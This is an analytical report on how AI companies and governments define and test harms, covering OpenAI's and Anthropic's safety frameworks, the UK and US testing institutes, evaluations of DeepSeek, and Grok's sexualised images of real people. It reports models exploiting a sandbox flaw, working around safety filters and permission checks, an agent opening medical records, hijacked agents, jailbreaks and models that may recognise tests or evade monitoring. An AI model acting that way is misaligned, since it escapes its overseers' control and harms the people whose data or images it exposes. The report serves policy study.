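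Anthropic also ran a related exercise in which five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included a specialist in plant diseases, while the biologists on the other three were all general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from teams with a specialist, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. All the teams used the model, so the exercise couldn't show how they would have done without it. Still, it suggests that AI can make up for much of a team's lack of specialist knowledge, which is what worries Anthropic about novel weapons.

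Evidence like this rarely proves that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether its models can significantly help novices make known weapons. It treats the models as if they can and applies the corresponding safeguards.

### OpenAI's five criteria

The *Preparedness Framework* has three "tracked" categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI requires a risk to meet five criteria before tracking it:

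- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify how frontier AI would lead to the harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with tools from around 2021.
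- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

Experiments with swapped names can measure discrimination in hiring, but such discrimination would probably not meet the other criteria. Employers discriminated long before 2021, and the damage builds up slowly. If a biased model cost a million people $5,000 each per year, the total would be $5 billion a year. That would be serious harm, but it would take 40 years to reach $200 billion.

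The measurability requirement excludes other harms, including some that could be far worse. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate list of "research" categories, explaining that much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so the danger can't be fully studied outside a classified setting. It also listed two abilities related to loss of control, a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction and its ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI considered its threat models for these abilities too immature for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive.

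Research categories have no High or Critical thresholds. They can still matter indirectly, because a model that reaches High in a tracked category may also need a report on safeguards against its own misbehavior.

Requiring risks to be measurable makes the list of risks depend on the state of testing as well as the size of the danger. The requirement is reasonable, since a threshold can't trigger safeguards if no test can show that a model has crossed it. But a company has less warning of an ability that scientists can't yet measure, which is a reason to worry more about it.

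In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It wrote that these risks did not meet its criteria, which require severe harm, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate influence operations. These measures address people who misuse a model, but the framework no longer set a persuasion threshold for models before release.

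### What the law added

Regulation led OpenAI to address persuasion again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from 2026, explains how the company meets California's law and the EU Code. It covers the Code's four specified risks, so it now includes harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI still uses the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks.

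The new document also sets a much lower threshold for severity, taken from California's law, of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet this threshold but would fall short of "severe harm" in the *Preparedness Framework*. The lower threshold would still exclude discrimination. The biased hiring model in the earlier example would do $1 billion of damage in about ten weeks, but through a huge number of separate decisions rather than a single incident.

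OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four risks. For the fourth, manipulation, it says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach. It thinks measures such as monitoring after release deal with many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

This is a sensible view of influence operations, which depend on fake accounts, audiences and timing that a laboratory test can't easily reproduce. But monitoring can only find a campaign after it has begun. The Code also requires signatories to define measurable tiers for manipulation. OpenAI's document contains none, but it is a public summary, so the full version may have them.

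In other areas, OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. It can't apply the same caution to manipulation, which has no published threshold.

OpenAI does have three tiers for loss of control, although it calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement:

| Tier | Ability to do tasks | Ability to evade control |
|---|---|---|
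| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but not as well as an expert | Deceives people only in narrow situations set up by testers |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of test, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control |

A model at Tier 2 could, by definition, hide the ability that places it in that tier. Evaluators could ask it to demonstrate this ability, but they would have to trust that it was performing as well as it could.

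The tiers also measure ability, although a much weaker model can cause trouble by acting without permission. The promotion agent that opened employees' medical records needed only ordinary computer skills. OpenAI's definition of loss of control covers a model evading the controls of its developer or user, which is broad enough to include this behaviour. But the agent could do this at Tier 1, and the tiers would not rank it as more dangerous than an agent that left the records alone.

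### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now in version 3.4, which took effect in July. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has thresholds for four dangers:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons;
- AI that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones;
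- AI that has enough access and ability to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, and doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. It says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that other parts of the company deal with other harms. Like OpenAI, Anthropic covers the EU Code and California's law in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

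According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

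This argument is partly right, but every developer can use it, including the least careful. The change also made the policy harder to enforce, because outsiders can more easily check whether a company has paused than whether it has made ambitious plans.

Under the recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. For sabotage, the argument should be that its AI systems will not make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The policy doesn't specify which tests would be enough, because Anthropic thinks the field is changing too quickly. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

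Anthropic makes its own arguments in risk reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, approve each report.

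Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report supports the second claim with several lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones.

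Such a combination is weaker evidence if its parts can fail for the same reason. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of two checks. If the checks are independent, it has a 1% chance of passing both. If it passes them by recognising that it is being tested, the chance could be close to 10%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

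### A threshold that no single model crossed

Unlike the weapons thresholds, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met if a company observes or expects a doubling in its AI's normal rate of improvement, and automation is plausibly a major cause. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one year. If computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

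This is hard to judge from tests of one model. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the previous policy's version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used non-public data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

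On 10 November Anthropic announced in an investor filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had stated in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

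The difference could affect whether Anthropic must get an external review. The policy requires one when a risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. If Anthropic applies the threshold to its overall progress and not to any particular model, it could argue that the requirement doesn't apply yet.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy lets the company pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but its firmer commitments depend on competitors. For example, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has or will soon have a sufficiently capable model and has clear evidence that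 no competitor is close behind.

### One system card, two kinds of result

The September system card covers many harms besides catastrophes. In the table below, "can block" marks harms that belong to the catastrophic or systemic risks that Anthropic must judge acceptable before release. "Only reported" marks harms for which the *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets no threshold, although Anthropic could still choose to delay the model.

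| Harm tested | Method | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Automated virology tests and expert red-teaming | Can block |
| Help with novel weapons | Biological design tasks, expert red-teaming and the crop disease exercise | Can block |
| Dangerous acceleration of AI research | Measures of research speed, comparison with Anthropic's researchers, and outside tests | Can block |
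| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Automated behavioural audits, monitoring of internal use, and tests of covert abilities | Can block |
| Cyberattacks | Tests of finding and exploiting software flaws | Can block |
| Large-scale manipulation | AI agents running influence campaigns against simulated people | Can block |
| Answers to harmful requests | Single requests and longer conversations | Only reported |
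| Harm to children or people in a mental health crisis | Tests of the model's responses | Only reported |
| Social and political bias | A question-answering benchmark and a test of political even-handedness | Only reported |
| Harm to the model's own welfare | Interviews with the model and monitoring of apparent distress | Only reported |

Even results marked "can block" don't automatically stop a release. Anthropic treated this model as able to help with known weapons and released it with safeguards. After companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", but still released the model.

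In the manipulation test, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range for Anthropic's Tier 2. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer seemed to distinguish well between models and because the targets were simulated. Those doubts are fair, but when Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, it assumed that it had. It doesn't seem to have been as cautious about manipulation.

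Results for everyday harms were mixed. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Safety instructions on Anthropic's own website improved the model's behaviour, but businesses that build products on it may not use the same instructions. Such a decline can appear in a system card without crossing any threshold in the policy.

The card also describes a real case similar to that of the promotion agent. During outside testing, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files that were supposed to be inaccessible, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. Through internal monitoring, Anthropic also found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish users' tasks. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, which could still mean up to 100 cases per million responses.

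Anthropic looked for behaviour like this because it worries about losing control of its models, and it assessed what it found mainly as evidence about the risk of a future catastrophe. If the files had been someone's medical records, the incident could have been a serious breach of privacy even if it had no bearing on that risk.

### Should the frameworks cover more?

It makes sense to treat irreversible harms separately, because a company can't recall an engineered pathogen the way it can retrain a biased hiring model and compensate rejected applicants. But compensation requires someone to discover the bias, which rejected applicants rarely can.

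Companies also have limited capacity for testing. Few people can judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would work, and a company that investigated every possible harm equally would probably investigate the worst ones badly. OpenAI similarly defends its high bar as a way to give the most severe risks proportionate attention.

This argument is less convincing for discrimination, because testing for bias doesn't require experts such as virologists. Three researchers, Gao, Jiang and Yan, ran a hiring experiment. The September system card has about 27 pages on the model's welfare and about seven on bias and election integrity. A shortage of weapons experts can't explain that difference, though page counts are a crude measure of effort.

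Another defence is that anti-discrimination law already applies to the employers and banks that use these models. The EU Code's drafters relied on a similar argument with the same weakness, which is that no single employer can see a pattern of rejections across many companies.

Two developers have included discrimination in their frameworks. NVIDIA, a chip company that also develops AI models, covers large-scale discrimination alongside risks such as cyberattacks. Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses, covers discriminatory outcomes, which makes commercial sense because its customers could be sued over them. These examples show that a company can include discrimination in such a framework, but not that doing so would change its release decisions.

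The arguments for a narrow scope justify keeping catastrophic risks in a separate framework, but they don't justify having no pass mark for other risks. A developer could treat bias as less dangerous than a pandemic and still set a largest acceptable gap between groups in a standard hiring test, then publicly explain its decision to release any model that exceeded it.

The frameworks also have weaknesses in how they handle the risks they cover. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria were grouped under identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored only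 52%.

Nearly all the companies failed to set numerical limits on acceptable risk, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and to search systematically for unknown risks. The study graded written frameworks, so a company with a vague framework might still test its models carefully. The scores are also out of date, because the study predates OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI has since added tiers for loss of control, which may help, but Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause even if its competitors do not.

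## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own thresholds and largely judge their own results. In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an institute to test advanced models independently of the companies. In 2025 each government renamed its institute and narrowed its purpose. If the definition of harm decides what evaluators test, the institutes' tests should have changed too.

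### Britain's original plan

Britain's testing institute began as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas planned for its early evaluations. Three were about security and control: whether models help criminals and weapon-makers, whether safeguards withstand determined attackers, and whether people could lose control of a model. The fourth, societal impacts, included privacy, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, psychological effects and damage to democracy. The institute was not a regulator and had no power to block a release.

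In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) described a bias test it had developed. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as the teenager's friend, recommend a career. They varied the teenager's sex and the parents' jobs. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model suggested becoming a diplomat in 93% of cases if the parents were affluent and 13% if they were less affluent. It suggested becoming a historian in 4% of cases for the affluent group and 74% for the less affluent one. The researchers chose careers because differences in earnings provide a rough measure of the harm. New York's hiring audits would miss this bias because they don't cover class.

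The institute had shown this work at the Bletchley Park summit, and cautioned that its demonstrations there were not meant as robust research. It planned more work on societal impacts, but focusing particularly on psychological effects and on what people come to believe, so bias was already becoming less of a priority a year before the government dropped it.

The first published model results, in the AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* of May 2024, were almost entirely about security. The institute gave five models hacking challenges and more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, and had three of the five attempt software tasks as agents. It also attacked the safeguards of four models, and each complied with almost every harmful request at least once in five attempts. It published no results on discrimination or privacy. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported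 on joint tests of the cyber and biological abilities of OpenAI's o1 model.

*Our First Year*, written by the institute's leaders, Ilott and Leung, still listed "impacts on society" among the institute's sets of tests in November 2024. But it also said the institute focused particularly on "the gravest of risks".

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse.

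In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. He also said the change to the institute matched what the public expected of such a body. His department would address bias through other work, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination.

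Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the institute's new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He also said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. Kyle's description fits the model results the institute had published, but not its founding plan, which named systemic discrimination.

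The critics quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's social effects. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, objected to the closer ties with defence, arguing that frontier models have weaknesses that could themselves threaten national security. There was also a political explanation. Kyle's language resembled the Trump administration's warnings that week against being too risk-averse about AI (Fortune, 2025).

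Kyle's division of labour depended on somebody else in his department testing for bias. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (July 2026) reported that the government would scrap the department and redistribute its functions. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office. Another team could take over the work on bias, but it might not have the institute's access to models before release.

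### What the British institute tested afterwards

The AI Security Institute's *Blog* gives a reasonable picture of its published work on either side of the renaming.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Hacking challenges | Simulated attacks with many steps |
| Chemistry and biology | Expert-written questions | Laboratory instructions and biological AI tools |
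| Loss of control | Software tasks for agents | Self-copying, escape from sandboxes and sabotage of safety research |
| Bias | The career-advice and image demonstrations | No posts on the subject |
| Privacy | Part of the founding plan | Leaks of sensitive information by agents, in an international exercise |
| Influence on people | A study of whether people want human-like AI | Persuasion, flattery and voters' use of chatbots |
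| Crime | Mostly cybercrime | Also fraud and child sexual abuse images |

The institute published about 25 posts before the renaming and about 70 after it. It labelled one of the earlier posts and four of the later ones "Human Influence", so the share hardly changed. None of the titles mentions bias or discrimination. Counting posts is a crude measure, because a post can report a major experiment or advertise a job, and the institute doesn't publish all its results.

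Some of the later societal research is substantial. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that over a third of British people had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Its findings on companionship came from a survey of 2,028 people and a Reddit forum for users of a companion app. During outages of the app, negative posts rose sharply and some users described withdrawal symptoms.

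A separate team studies dependence on AI in critical services, emotional dependence, fraud, and instability in financial markets. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* explains that the team chose risks that current or near-term frontier AI makes possible, that could do serious harm, and that the team could feasibly track and reduce. Discrimination by hiring tools seems to meet all these conditions. Difficulty of measurement therefore does not easily explain its absence from the list, especially since the institute had already built a bias test.

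The security tests became much more demanding. In one study for the trends report, people without scientific training wrote instructions for recovering a virus, which is easier than carrying them out. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have.

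The institute also expanded its work on loss of control. In 2026, it had to disclose that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations.

### The American institute becomes CAISI

On 3 June 2025 the American government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

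CAISI would still test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI with that of "adversary" countries, track the adoption of foreign models, and look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in those models. Lutnick also wanted it to help resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. By contrast, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

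### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek supports both readings. The evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and others built by CAISI with universities and other agencies. Most of the results below come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper American model as GPT-5 mini, and the trade publication iHLS describes the political questions.

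| What CAISI measured | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Tasks in software, cybersecurity and other fields | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Cost | Expense of reaching similar performance on 13 benchmarks | GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model |
| Hijacking | Malicious instructions meant to divert an agent from its user's task | Agents on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey |
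| Jailbreaking | Openly malicious requests, using a common trick to get around safeguards | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94%, against 8% for American models |
| Chinese government narratives | 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads from model-sharing sites | Up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

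The two attack tests would be useful under almost any definition of harm. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, which would equally worry product engineers, privacy lawyers and military officers.

A slow or expensive model doesn't injure anyone, and wide adoption is a harm only if the evaluator already regards reliance on the supplier as dangerous, as Lutnick did. He called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" and announced that "American AI dominates".

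CAISI's narratives test is a bias test within a security programme. It checked only whether models repeated the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, so a model could repeat any other government's propaganda and still get a perfect score. By contrast, the Dutch data protection authority's test of voting advice counted bias towards any party.

CAISI refined the test for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and that it was even less censored in Spanish and Arabic. An English-only test would have made the model look much less censored than it is for Chinese speakers.

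### CAISI's work in 2026

By the spring of 2026, CAISI's published evaluation of a new DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, covered only capability and cost. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months.

To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, then assumes:

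chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On CAISI's published scale, 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The single score is convenient for measuring a race between countries, but it doesn't measure how either model treats people.

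CAISI also reported that V4 was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing its finding from the year before. To their credit, its officials published this result even though it didn't suit Lutnick's message, and they had committed to their benchmarks before seeing the scores.

In July the British institute and CAISI jointly assessed a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading American models. CAISI agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, mainly for cybersecurity risks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes, and its agreement with the British institute includes research on societal resilience.

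### What Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek

In January 2025, eight months before CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. The Garante also asked about the data used for training and, if DeepSeek had gathered personal data from the web, how it had informed the people concerned.

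DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante considered the answer completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

The Garante didn't need to run the model to ask any of this. It relied on the company's reply and privacy documents, and a better benchmark score would have made no difference. The Garante couldn't have used CAISI's benchmarks to answer its questions. For the V4 evaluation, CAISI ran the model itself on cloud servers, so the test didn't involve DeepSeek's app or the company's handling of users' data.

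A business could do the same and avoid sending its customers' conversations to DeepSeek. That would deal with the Garante's main worry about storage in China, but an agent built on the R1-0528 model would still be easy to hijack. Someone who used DeepSeek's app only for recipes would have little to fear from hijacked agents, but DeepSeek would still hold their data.

The same fact can point to different harms. The Center for Internet Security, an American nonprofit, notes in *DeepSeek* that the company stores users' prompts, account information and device data in China, and warns that this could attract state-sponsored spies. For the Garante, collecting this information without a valid legal basis would violate people's rights even if no spy ever read the information.

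### Whether the new purpose changed the tests

In Britain the renaming mostly confirmed a choice the institute had already made. Its first published model results, released nine months before Kyle's announcement, covered weapons, hacking, agents and safeguards. Expertise probably explains much of this choice. The founding paper argued that only governments could run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge, whereas any university can run a bias test.

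The change still made it harder for the institute to justify testing models for discrimination. The institute tests leading models before the public can use them, while most universities have to wait for the release, so it could check a model for discrimination before thousands of employers build it into their hiring tools. Before 2025 it could have expanded its career-advice experiment into a routine test of this kind. Now it would have to explain why it was working on a subject that ministers had told it not to focus on.

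The American tests changed more than the British ones. CAISI continued the old institute's tests of cyber and biological abilities, which supports the claim of continuity. But it also compared costs, counted downloads and searched for Chinese narratives. These measures follow closely from the tasks Lutnick set in June 2025, and CAISI published its first results on them within four months.

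## Grok's sexualised images of real people

The British government announced that its AI Security Institute would study AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Less than a year later, Grok was making sexualised images of children for ordinary users and posting them on X.

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk also owns the social network X, where Grok replies to users from its own account. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs. Users could have Grok remove a person's clothes, put them in a bikini or place them in a sexual pose. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes pictures of children undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes apparently being physically harmed.

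### Two estimates of the scale

The New York Times (2026) analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out images containing women, and another classified those images as sexual or not. People then checked a selection. The resulting estimate was at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

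The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, also counted men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. CCDH then scaled these up:

estimated total = share of the sample × all images Grok made

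This gives about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Mistakes by the software could widen that range.

CCDH's figure of 3 million is an estimate of sexualised images, not of violations or victims. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented, and some adults may have edited their own pictures. One woman could also appear in hundreds of images. The estimate for children is easier to interpret, because a child's consent would make no difference.

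### How X and xAI responded

Musk at first joined in by reposting generated pictures of himself and others in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. In early January, X put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, in a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

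On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users, who could still use it to undress strangers in images. On 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people after that. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the platform.

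### What xAI had tested

xAI had published a risk framework and test results months earlier. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 dealt with malicious use, mainly help with weapons and cyberattacks, and with loss of control. The model card for Grok 4, from the same month, reported how the model handled plainly illegal requests and attempts to hijack it, how often it was dishonest or flattered users, and what it knew about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. These tests covered written answers and the actions of agents. Even perfect scores would have been no guide to what an image tool would do with somebody's photograph.

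Five choices turn a definition of harm into a test, and one of them, the amount of harm that counts, is the clearest reason a catastrophe framework would leave out Grok's sexualised images. The images did serious damage that did not depend on anyone dying. Like the losses from a biased hiring model, that damage came from a huge number of separate acts, so even a total above $1 billion would not meet California's threshold, which applies to a single incident.

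The choice of what to test mattered just as much. An image tool that undresses people is harmful anywhere, but on X a stranger could take a photograph from a woman's post and have Grok publish the altered version where her followers would see it. Tests of the language model would not detect this. X's risk assessments also missed it because they covered the social network but not Grok.

Evaluators also have to decide whom to protect. The victim was usually neither the user nor the customer, so a product test that measured only how well Grok worked for its users could have counted each of these images as a success.

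Before launch, a tester could have found the problem in a few minutes using a photograph of a consenting colleague.

### The laws that did reach it

Several laws applied because they protect the person in the picture or restrict what a platform may spread.

| Law | Harm it addresses | Who has to answer for it | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| British criminal law | Intimate images of adults without consent, and any of children | The person who makes, requests or shares the image | New offence in force since 6 February 2026 |
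| British data protection law | Unlawful or unfair use of personal data | X and xAI | Investigation opened 3 February 2026 |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Users encountering illegal content | X | Investigation opened 12 January 2026, still open |
| EU Digital Services Act | Systemic risks, including to fundamental rights | X | Investigation opened 26 January 2026, still open |
| EU AI Act | AI that makes such images | Providers and professional users | Ban in force since 2 December 2026 |

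British law already prohibited sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-generated one. Creating or requesting one became an offence only on 6 February, after the worst of the episode. The law was stricter on such images of children, since possessing one is a crime whether or not AI made it.

In a February update, Britain's communications regulator explained a gap in the Online Safety Act (Ofcom (2026)). The Act covers content that users share with each other or find through a search, so it applies if Grok posts an undressed picture of a woman on X. But if the standalone app shows the same picture only to the man who asked for it, Ofcom can't investigate its creation, even though the harm to her rights is much the same. A narrower rule requires age checks for pornography, which protects children from seeing the image but doesn't help the woman in it. Later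 that month Keir Starmer, then prime minister, set out plans to bring chatbots under the Act, as City AM reported.

Data protection law doesn't have this gap, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data wherever the company processes it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, is examining how xAI developed Grok and whether it had appropriate safeguards against harmful images.

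Ofcom is investigating whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, including whether it updated its assessment before making a significant change to the service, according to Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). Ofcom's researchers also planned to use their own accounts in February and March to study X and Grok on X, in what Digital Policy Alert calls a "behavioural audit". xAI's published tests had not covered X and Grok together.

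On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom staff had found that unverified accounts could view some age-restricted pornography, and that X had fixed this. The flaw was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom has made no finding on Grok and aims to publish another update by the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

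### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring the missing test. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to look for systemic risks from their services at least once a year, then take reasonable measures against them. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, and platforms must consider how severe and how likely each one is. They must also assess these risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

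X has published three annual reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. In them, X treated the protection of minors mostly as checking ages and keeping children away from unsuitable content, which does little to protect a child whose photograph an adult has uploaded. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on the platform a "low risk item".

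Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have included it in its assessment. X could argue that Grok is xAI's product and belongs in someone else's assessment, but that seems hard to defend for the version that replies to posts on X.

The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced these risks, including gender-based violence and harm to mental well-being. It is also investigating whether X submitted a special risk report before deploying Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still pending in early December.

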